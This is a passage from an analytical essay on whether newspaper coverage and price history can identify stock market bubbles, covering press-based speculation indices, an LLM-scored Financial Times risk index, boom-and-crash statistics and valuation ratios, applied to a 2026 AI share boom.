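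What counts as unusual, however, depends on the period. The index averaged 2.79 in the highest quarter of years and 0.30 in the lowest, so a reading of 1.0 would be more than three times the average for the quiet years but about a third of the average for the busy ones. If coverage in *The Economist* varied as much, comparing it with the full 170 years could hide a real boom in a quiet decade.

The results for share prices fit less well with the claims for the *Economist* index. British share prices rose by more than 20% on average in the five years after months in the top quarter for talk of speculation, compared with about 9% after months in the bottom quarter. Techkoll reported the opposite pattern for the *Economist* index and the Nasdaq, with lower returns after high readings. Both results could be true, because the British figures mostly compare one era with another, and the era with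 less talk of speculation included two world wars. They don't show what happened after months with more talk of speculation than was usual for their decade.

Talk of speculation was also higher around banking crises. The index averaged 1.92 in the 19 crisis years and 1.31 in the others. It typically rose over the five years before a crisis, then dipped slightly in the crisis year. In a regression on annual bank failures, a five-year rise in the index predicted more failures the following year, but a one-year rise was not a statistically reliable predictor. The researchers conclude that the damage from a speculative episode can take up to two years to show in the banks, but don't claim to have proved that speculation causes crises.

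That caution is justified, partly because seven of the 11 crises came between 1825 and 1879, when talk of speculation was high for decades and loose regulation could have encouraged both speculation and bad lending. The figures for bank failures also depend on a few extreme years. In the quarter of years with the most failures, the index averaged 1.22, against 0.95 in the quarter with the fewest, but its median was lower, at 0.53 against 0.76.

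### Fear of crashes and financial stress

Newspapers also become more alarmed after prices have fallen. In *Crash Narratives*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2022) studied how *The Wall Street Journal* refers to past crashes. References to 1929 spiked in October 1987, when American shares had their worst day since that crash. The 1987 crash then became the usual comparison, and the newspaper referred to it more than 2,000 times in the following decades.

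Counting references misses articles that tell the same kind of story without naming a year. The researchers therefore used Doc2Vec, which represents each article as a list of numbers, with similar lists for articles with similar wording patterns. For more than 30 years of news, they measured how closely each day's articles resembled those from the days after the 1929 and 1987 crashes. To check for look-ahead bias, they also fitted a new model for each year using only earlier articles.

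The resemblance was strong during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. The day after it rose, more people searched the internet for crash-related terms, and individual investors gave higher probabilities of a crash in surveys. Institutional investors' estimates didn't change. A stronger resemblance also predicted a higher VIX, an index of how much share prices are likely to swing, but had no significant relationship with later market returns.

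That last result is a reason for caution about using press alarm to forecast a crash. The study makes it more plausible that journalists reuse an old template when markets look frightening, and it suggests that ordinary investors become more frightened when journalists do this. It doesn't directly test the *Economist* index, because an article that reads like one from October 1987 describes a fall, while a useful bubble warning has to come before one.

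*A SPOT in the dark*, a European Central Bank working paper by Kellner, Lang and colleagues, used a method much closer to that of Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, read about 1.065 million *Financial Times* articles from January 2005 to May 2026. It first discarded those that weren't mainly about economics or finance, which left 654,000. It then picked out about 146,000 that described a possible trigger, meaning an event that could seriously harm the euro area's economy or financial system within a year. Finally, it rated each trigger's probability and severity from 0 to 3.

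The researchers' index, SPOT, multiplies probability by severity for each economic or financial article and averages the results, counting articles that describe no trigger as zero. If 25 of 100 articles score 2 for both and the rest score zero, the index is 1.0, close to its actual average. It peaked around the start of the 2008 crisis, the euro debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Adding SPOT to a model of how badly the economy might do improved the fit by more than 6% for the next quarter and more than 10% for the next year, although the sample included two financial crises, which suit such an index.

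Kellner and colleagues distinguish triggers from vulnerabilities, such as overpriced assets and heavy borrowing. SPOT covers only the triggers, so it doesn't measure bubbles. The index spiked in spring 2026 because of war in the Middle East, which has no bearing on whether AI shares were overpriced.

The paper is more helpful on whether language models can measure alarm at all. The researchers gave several models the same sample of 100 articles from each month.

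| Model | Articles flagged as triggers | Correlation of its index with GPT-4o-mini's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 0.85 |

GPT-4o flagged fewer than a third as many articles as GPT-4o-mini, yet their indices mostly rose and fell together. Changes in alarm therefore depend much less on the choice of model than the level of alarm does. This is good evidence for the reasoning behind the "crying wolf" result, but also a reason to doubt that the 20% average crash probability reflects only what journalists wrote. Kellner and colleagues also found that asking for a number on a continuous scale gave less stable answers than offering four categories, which is a reason for caution in any study that asks a model for an exact probability.

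One study tested for look-ahead bias by comparing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini. If hindsight affected the answers, the two models should disagree more about articles from the months covered only by GPT-5-mini's training data. Their agreement stayed at about 83%. The test isn't very sensitive, because roughly 74 of those 83 percentage points come from articles that both models labeled as describing no trigger. Both models' training data also covers the outcome of 2008, so comparing them can't show whether hindsight raised the scores for 2007.

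### Why articles about single stocks rarely mention a bubble

Research on individual companies seems to contradict the idea that the press recognises bubbles. Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School and Robin Greenwood of Harvard studied American stocks that soared and then crashed between 1980 and 2023. According to the abstract of their paper, "Bubble Beliefs", in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), media coverage rarely used the word "bubble", even during the crashes.

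The financial writer Powell (2026) reports in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* that the study covers 5,306 episodes. In each, the share price had at least doubled in a year and was still rising, and the company's market value was more than five times its annual sales or book value (assets minus debts, as recorded in its accounts). The price then fell by at least half within two years. Fewer than 10% of articles used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and that proportion didn't increase once the crash had begun.

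Professional investors were no more alert. At the peak, analysts expected these stocks to return an average of 52% over the next year, and only 7% of the forecasts were negative. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, had bet against about 5% of the shares, less than for the average stock.

If journalists missed thousands of bubbles in single stocks but recognised the big ones, the likeliest reason is that articles about a company and articles about the market have different purposes. A report on Yahoo's quarterly results in 1999 had little reason to discuss whether technology shares as a whole were overpriced, but other articles did discuss it. In *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, the finance scholar Lamont cites a count by James Mackintosh of *The Wall Street Journal*, who found that journalists used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999. Lamont also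 notes that Stolborg and Greenwood's finding concerns individual stocks.

An invented example shows how both findings could be true. Suppose a newspaper prints 900 articles a month about technology companies, 5% of which warn of a bubble, and 100 about the technology market, 10% of which do. That makes 55 warnings a month. If the share of market articles that warn of a bubble rises to 40%, the total rises to 85. An index of all the articles would rise by more than half, but a researcher who looked only at company coverage would see no change.

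The 10% figure may not be low. In *The Times*, only 6.7% of business articles used any of the five stems that Quinn and colleagues searched for, and about 0.3% used "bubble". The word lists and periods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if 8% of the articles about a stock call it overvalued, that could be much more than is normal for most stocks. The claim about loud warnings depends on how far they rise above their normal level, which can't be judged from a figure for the boom alone.

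Powell writes that there is little evidence that the press recognised a bubble forming in Yahoo's shares. Joachim Klement, discussing the same research in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, describes bubble coverage that intensified about a year before the peak. Both descriptions could be accurate if the share of sceptical articles rose but stayed low.

Many of the 5,306 episodes may not have been bubbles in the usual sense either. A small drug company's shares might double on promising early results and halve when a later trial fails, and a journalist would not be wrong to avoid calling that a bubble. Bad luck at one company is much less likely to bring down a whole market, so market-wide episodes are a fairer test of whether journalists can recognise overpricing.

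The difference between stocks and markets doesn't explain everything. GameStop was a single stock, but journalists were using words like "bubble" and "mania" while its price was still surging in 2021, probably because its rise had become national news. An episode's size can also affect whether it shows up in an index. The *Times* index didn't spike during the 1890s booms in bicycle and brewing shares, which Quinn and colleagues attribute to the small size of the two industries. The newspaper's journalists used the word "mania" extensively during both booms, but their articles were too few to move an average for the whole business section. In most of Stolborg and Greenwood's episodes, by contrast, the coverage contained few warnings.

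The distinction between company articles and market articles probably explains most of the contradiction, though a proper test would compare the two in the same newspaper over the same months. Even so, a reader who relied on company coverage to decide when to sell a share would usually have had no warning.

Stolborg and Greenwood found that optimism predicted crashes. According to Powell, when analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crash rose from 67% to 75%. This may help explain why the *Economist* index works, since it counts euphoria among investors as well as warnings.

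### Whether talk of a bubble rules one out

Some investors argue that widespread worry about a bubble is reassuring. Lamont quotes Cathie Wood, chief executive of the technology investment firm ARK, who said in November 2025 that the number of people worried about an AI bubble "actually reassures me" and contrasted this with the dot-com years. Her colleague Brett Winton added that it is hard for there to be a bubble if everybody is asking about one.

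Worried investors may hold back or sell early, which should limit how far prices rise, because a bubble needs enthusiastic buyers. But they may still buy in the hope of reselling at a profit, so prices can rise while everyone discusses whether they are too high.

Wood's contrast with the dot-com years is wrong, as Lamont shows with headlines from *The New York Times*. In January 1999 the newspaper reported that economists rejected the idea of a stock market bubble, implying that others had suggested there was one. In March 2000 it ran an interview in which the economist Franco Modigliani said there was a bubble and it would burst. The argument was just as public in June 1929, when a headline described a Senate debate about a "speculative orgy", although people rarely used the word "bubble" then. Lamont adds that people wrote poems and songs about the bubbles of 1720 while they were happening.

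Lamont proposes as a rule of thumb that if you have to ask whether you are in a bubble, you probably are, or are getting close. His examples show that people talked about bubbles during famous bubbles, but not how often they did so at other times, so they don't establish the rule. He acknowledges that he hasn't done a rigorous analysis over time.

Suppose bubbles fill 20% of all months and people talk widely about bubbles in 90% of those months. If people also talk widely about them in 60% of normal months, hearing such talk raises the probability of a bubble only from 20% to 27%. If they do so in just 15% of normal months, the probability rises to 60%. For Wood to be right, people would have to talk about bubbles less during a bubble than at other times. The *Economist* index, which was higher in bubble months in 74% of comparisons, is evidence against that.

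Powell defended a version of Wood's view in January 2026. American searches for "AI bubble" had peaked in early November and then fallen to a small fraction of that level, and he argued that November had probably been the safer moment. He based this on Stolborg and Greenwood's finding that few people warn of a bubble before a crash. But showing that warnings make a crash less likely would require comparing coverage of soaring stocks that crashed with coverage of those that didn't. Powell reports such comparisons for analysts' forecasts, short selling and the cost of borrowing shares, but not for news articles. By March, in *Nobody warns you before a bubble bursts*, he had moved to the more defensible position that an absence of warnings "tells you nothing useful".

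Klement and Lamont disagree less than Klement's title suggests. Klement doubts that bubble talk means a crash is near, and notes that about a quarter of the stocks in the study took more than a year after their peak to lose half their value. Lamont is writing about whether a bubble exists. They do disagree about how useful press worries are, since Klement thinks investors can't trust them as a signal of crash risk.

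Lamont didn't follow his own rule very strictly. When he wrote the essay in early 2026, newspapers were full of headlines about an AI bubble, and he still judged that the market hadn't reached one.

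## What the history of prices shows

Lamont bases his judgement mainly on share prices and share sales, not on newspapers. Researchers can use fixed rules to search price records for bubbles. They define a boom as a rise of a certain size within a certain time and a crash as a fall of a certain size, then count how many booms ended in crashes.

Any count of how often steep price rises lead to a collapse has to include the booms that never collapsed, which a list of famous collapses leaves out.

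### Industry booms since 1928

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argued that nobody had found a way to predict the decline. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested this on 48 American industries. It defined a boom as an industry's shares returning at least 100% over two years, beating the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and returning at least 50% over five years. It defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

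In this test, 21 of 40 booms (53%) crashed, compared with 14% for any industry in any two-year period. The researchers then changed the size of the boom and repeated the test for industries in other countries, where the usual crash rate was 24%.

| Minimum two-year gain, both absolute and relative to the market | US booms | Share that crashed | Foreign booms | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
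| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The 80% figure represents 12 of only 15 booms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Even that range assumes the booms were independent, and the uncertainty is larger because several of the 40 booms belonged to the market of the late 1920s and several more to the dot-com bubble. The foreign figures rise less steeply and rest on more cases, so they are probably a safer guide to very large booms.

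Fama was right about average returns. After a 100% boom, American industries gained 7% on average over the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. Even the industries that later crashed rose another 30% on average before they did, over about six months. Software shares met the boom rule three times. They more than doubled again after August 1978 and rose 42% in the two years after October 1992. An investor who had learned from those two booms would have kept the shares after they met the rule again in March 1999, through a further 59% gain in 11 months and the 60% fall that followed.

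Greenwood and colleagues also compared the booms that crashed with those that didn't. In the booms that crashed, 34% of companies had recently issued a substantial amount of new stock, compared with 22% in the others. Prices had also become more volatile, had risen faster in the second year, and had risen most among younger companies. Heavy trading was equally common in both groups, and American industries with rapid sales growth were no less likely to crash. With 11 features and only 40 booms, some differences would appear by chance, but six remained statistically significant after a correction for this.

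### The whole market since 1792

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) used a much stricter definition for the market as a whole. A boom counted as a bubble only if prices later lost the entire gain, so a market that had risen from 100 to 150 had to fall back to 100. The paper applied this definition to the monthly share prices of 100 large American companies, excluding dividends.

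| Gain over three years | Months that qualified | Same gain again within five years | Whole gain lost within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% | 65 | 7 | 10 |

The 50 reversals in the first row make up less than 2% of about 2,700 months, which is why the researchers call bubbles extremely rare. Their counts show more reversals than further booms for doublings, although they write that further booms outnumbered reversals at every threshold. Neither number in the doublings row means much, because neighbouring months share most of the same three-year window, so a single crash could account for all ten reversals.

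The rule is strict enough to exclude the dot-com boom when it is measured from the March 2000 peak. The S&P 500 rose from 757 at the end of March 1997 to 1,499 at the end of March 2000, and its lowest month-end in the next five years was 815. It didn't lose the whole gain until February 2009, which was too late to count. The boom does count as a bubble when measured from August 2000, because the index had been at 899 three years earlier, above the later low of 815.

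Results are similar in other countries. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), a study of 42 stock markets from 1900 to 2014, found that markets that doubled later lost those gains about 10% of the time, according to the summary in NBER's *Market Bubbles* (2016). The international evidence matters because the American market has been unusually successful. Goetzmann and colleagues acknowledge that a study of shares in pre-revolutionary Russia would have reached gloomier conclusions about recovery.

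They also studied industries, defining a boom as prices doubling in 12 months and a crash as prices halving. After a boom, both a crash and another boom were more likely than usual. Higher volatility can produce this pattern without any change in the average return. If yearly returns follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a loss of 40% or more has about a 2% chance. If the standard deviation doubles, that chance rises to about 16%, and the chance of a gain of 40% or more rises by the same amount.

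The two American studies disagree about whether that is the whole explanation, which may partly be because they used different time windows. Greenwood and colleagues found that a boom made a crash much more likely even among equally volatile industries, and that it didn't make another boom more likely. Both studies found that crashes are more common after booms. A 53% chance of a crash is a serious risk, but a forecast of a crash at those odds would be wrong almost half the time.

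They also agree that industry booms have tended to come before poor returns for the whole market. On average, the market earned nothing in the two years after the 40 booms. This could matter to people who own no AI shares, since moving money from a booming industry into a broad index fund would often have given little protection.

### Applying the rules to AI shares

Accounts of the 2026 market don't give a two-year return for AI shares as a group, so the industry rule can be expressed only as a price to reach. Nvidia is a rough stand-in, because it dominates any index of chip makers weighted by company size. Its shares closed at about $121 on 30 September 2024. If the American market returned 30% over the following two years, the rule would require a return of 130%:

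$121 × 2.30 = about $278

The 12-month rule starts from the closing price on 30 September 2025, about $187, so the shares would have had to reach $374. If the whole chip industry passed the two-year test, the historical rate of crashes within two years would be at least 53%, compared with 36% if the industry gained only 75%.

Whether a fall counts as a crash also depends on the rule. Nvidia's drop of about 48% by late November would be a crash under the 40% rule but not under the rule that requires prices to halve. But Nvidia is only one company in the AI industry, and other AI shares may have fallen less.

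The rule for the whole market is easier to apply. The S&P 500 stood at 4,288 at the end of September 2023, so a three-year boom of 50% required

4,288 × 1.5 = 6,432

The index ended 2025 at about 6,845, and American shares were close to record highs in August 2026, so it very probably passed the test. Of the 394 earlier months that passed, 13% were followed by a complete reversal within five years and 37% by another gain of at least 50%. A complete reversal would take the index back to 4,288, 37% below its level at the end of 2025.

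### Whether uncertainty can justify high prices

A boom can also be a reasonable response to uncertainty about how fast companies will grow. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) argues that there was not necessarily one. The share in the earlier example will pay a £5 dividend next year and has a required return of 8%. If investors know that the dividend will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth £167. If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the share is worth either £100 or £500, which averages £300. The uncertainty raises the value by 80%, even though average growth is still 5%.

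In their own, more extreme example, a share priced at 50 times its dividend, with a required return of 20%, needs growth of 18% a year if growth is known. If growth could be anywhere from about 6% to just under 20%, the average needed is only 13%. But the formula's price approaches infinity as growth nears 20%, so growth rates above 19% account for about 62% of the value while covering only 7% of the range. The example shows how uncertainty raises value, but it relies heavily on very unlikely growth rates.

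Pastor and Veronesi's full model avoids this problem by assuming that competition eventually removes a company's extra profits, after 20 years on average for the Nasdaq as a whole. At the peak in March 2000, Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value. Pastor and Veronesi consider a case in which investors require shares to return 3 percentage points a year more than safe assets and expect Nasdaq companies to be 3 points more profitable than older ones. The model gives a ratio of 4.87 if there is no uncertainty about that extra profitability, and the observed 8.55 if the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3.38 points.

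The same uncertainty implies yearly price volatility of about 47%, close to the 41% to 47% observed in Nasdaq shares. This match is the best evidence for the argument, because the researchers chose the uncertainty to fit prices, not volatility. The model does less well with Amazon and the travel site Priceline, whose prices would have required far more volatility than seemed plausible. The researchers claim only that irrationality isn't needed to explain the Nasdaq's peak, not that investors were fully rational.

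The main reply compares bond prices with share prices. Suppose a company owes its bondholders 80 and will certainly be worth 100. The bonds are worth 80 and the shares 20. If the company is instead equally likely to be worth 40 or 200, the shares rise to an average of 60 but the bonds fall to 60, because bondholders bear some of the losses and can never receive more than 80. Uncertainty should therefore raise share prices and lower bond prices, while simple optimism should raise both.

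Cremers and Yan (2016), in *Uncertainty and Valuations*, tested this on American companies from 1994 to 2006. Younger companies, whose prospects are presumably less certain, did have higher share valuations. But their bonds were more expensive rather than cheaper in the simpler tests, and showed no reliable price difference in the strictest ones. Several other measures of uncertainty gave mixed results.

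In a comment also titled *Uncertainty and Valuations*, Pastor and Veronesi (2016) disputed that this was a proper test of their idea but agreed that economists need to think harder about how to measure uncertainty. The bond evidence weakens their explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a company's age may reflect many things besides uncertainty.

The argument implies that the price-earnings ratios of AI shares should fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). That can happen without a crash if earnings grow faster than prices.

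A later model by Pastor and Veronesi gives a different reason for prices to fall. As the whole economy adopts a new technology, investors can no longer avoid its risks by spreading their money, so they pay less for its shares even while profits rise. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, argue that with realistic settings this produces a bubble only if everyone must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. If the economy can adopt it at any time, prices simply rise. They found that profits and prices fell together in the dot-com crash, and that AI companies' profits and prices were still rising together in early 2026. The autumn fall in AI shares would fit Pastor and Veronesi's model only if expected profits kept rising.

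### Two valuation ratios that disagree

A price-earnings ratio divides a company's share price by its earnings per share. The forward ratio uses the earnings that analysts expect over the next 12 months. For the S&P 500 it was 19.0 in mid-October 2026, down from above 22 a year earlier and around 25 in March 2000. The cyclically adjusted ratio uses average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, so that one very good or bad year doesn't distort it. On 1 October it was about 41, compared with a long-run average of about 17 and a dot-com peak of 44.

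The ratios use nearly the same share prices, so the gap comes almost entirely from earnings. Expected earnings were about 41 / 19 = 2.2 times the ten-year average. If earnings had grown at a steady 4% a year after inflation, expected earnings would have been only about 1.2 times the average, and a forward ratio of 19 would have implied a cyclically adjusted ratio of about 23. Some of the gap arises because analysts' forecasts usually leave out one-off losses that the ten-year average includes, but most of it probably reflects an unusually fast rise in profits.

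Investors who rely on the forward ratio are therefore assuming that rise will last. If the forecasts proved 30% too high, the true forward ratio would have been about 25, roughly its level in March 2000. But if AI has raised profits permanently, the cyclically adjusted ratio would make shares look too expensive, because it gives earnings from 2017 as much weight as those from 2026.

The higher ratio looks worrying compared with its level in past industry booms. Greenwood and colleagues found that in the month a boom first met their rule, the market's cyclically adjusted ratio averaged about 25 for booms that later crashed and 19 for those that didn't. But before the AI boom, the ratio had been above 40 only around the dot-com peak, so there is just one earlier case to compare. Both ratios also cover 500 large companies, many of which have little to do with AI.

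### Lamont's four signs

In January 2026, Lamont saw three of his four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, bubble beliefs and an inflow of new investors. The fourth, companies selling new shares, was still missing. He treats executives as the "smart money" because they know their companies well and have a reason to sell stock when it is expensive.

By November Lamont had found the fourth. Lichtenberg reports that American companies issued $2.4 trillion more stock than they bought back in the 12 months to 12 November. A year earlier, they had bought back slightly more than they issued. But $2.2 trillion of the total came from the June listing of the rocket company SpaceX, because Lamont's method counts the company's full market value, not just the shares sold. Without SpaceX, the total was $192 billion.

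Seven of the largest technology companies issued a net $276 billion of stock. The rest of the market, excluding SpaceX, must still have bought back about $84 billion more than it issued. By Lamont's measure, net issuance is 3.1% of the market's value, but only about 0.25% without SpaceX. A few giant companies have switched from buying back stock to issuing it, but there is not yet a general rush to sell.

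Lamont isn't sure why companies are selling shares. They may think their shares are overpriced, or they may need money for data centres. The second motive would make issuance a weaker sign of a bubble, although expensive shares also make it cheaper to raise that money. The industry study counted how many companies issued stock, not how many dollars they raised. By that measure, SpaceX would count as one company, and the evidence for a wave of issuance would look much weaker.

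Lamont's case also rests on long-term interest rates, which rose by about one percentage point after inflation during the year. Higher rates lower the value of distant profits. In the earlier example, raising the required return from 8% to 9% cuts a share's value from £167 to £125. Lamont still told *Fortune* that the market was "not absurdly overvalued". Conditions that would make him certain include a successful listing by Anthropic and a wave of smaller listings, perhaps five a week. Anthropic listed the day after the article appeared and closed 17% higher, so the first condition may already be met.

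### Where prices and newspapers agree and conflict

Lamont's 70% falls between the newspaper study's readings of 97% and about 40%. The cyclically adjusted ratio supports the comparison with March 2000, but the forward ratio suggests investors were paying less for expected profits than they did then. The price studies also support the economists' distinction between recognising a bubble and predicting when it will burst.

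They conflict more clearly on how common bubbles are. By the earlier estimate, the 22 bubbles could fill 39% of the archive's months, but complete reversals followed fewer than 2% of months in the American market. Much of the gap comes from the stricter definition and from counting only one market. The starting figure still greatly affects how likely a bubble is after an alarm. The earlier alarm was 3.5 times as common in bubble months as in normal ones, so it would raise a 2% probability to only 7%. If the crashes that follow industry booms count as bubbles, it would raise their 53% rate to 80%. Even then, 80% is probably too high, because journalists write more warnings when prices have soared, so the alarm and the boom are partly the same evidence.

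The price record also gives reason to doubt the claim that a crash followed every time the index rose above 40% to 50%. Even among the largest American industry booms, a fifth weren't followed by a crash within two years.

The evidence on later returns conflicts too. Techkoll reports that high index readings came before lower Nasdaq returns, but steep price rises alone didn't predict unusually low returns for American industries. If the index does predict lower returns, it must contain information that the size of a boom doesn't. Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis could test this on the 40 industry booms, because their archive of *The Economist* covers all of them. They would need to score only the articles published before each boom met the rule, then compare the 21 booms that crashed with the 19 that didn't. If journalists were equally alarmed in both groups, the index would mostly be measuring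 share prices.
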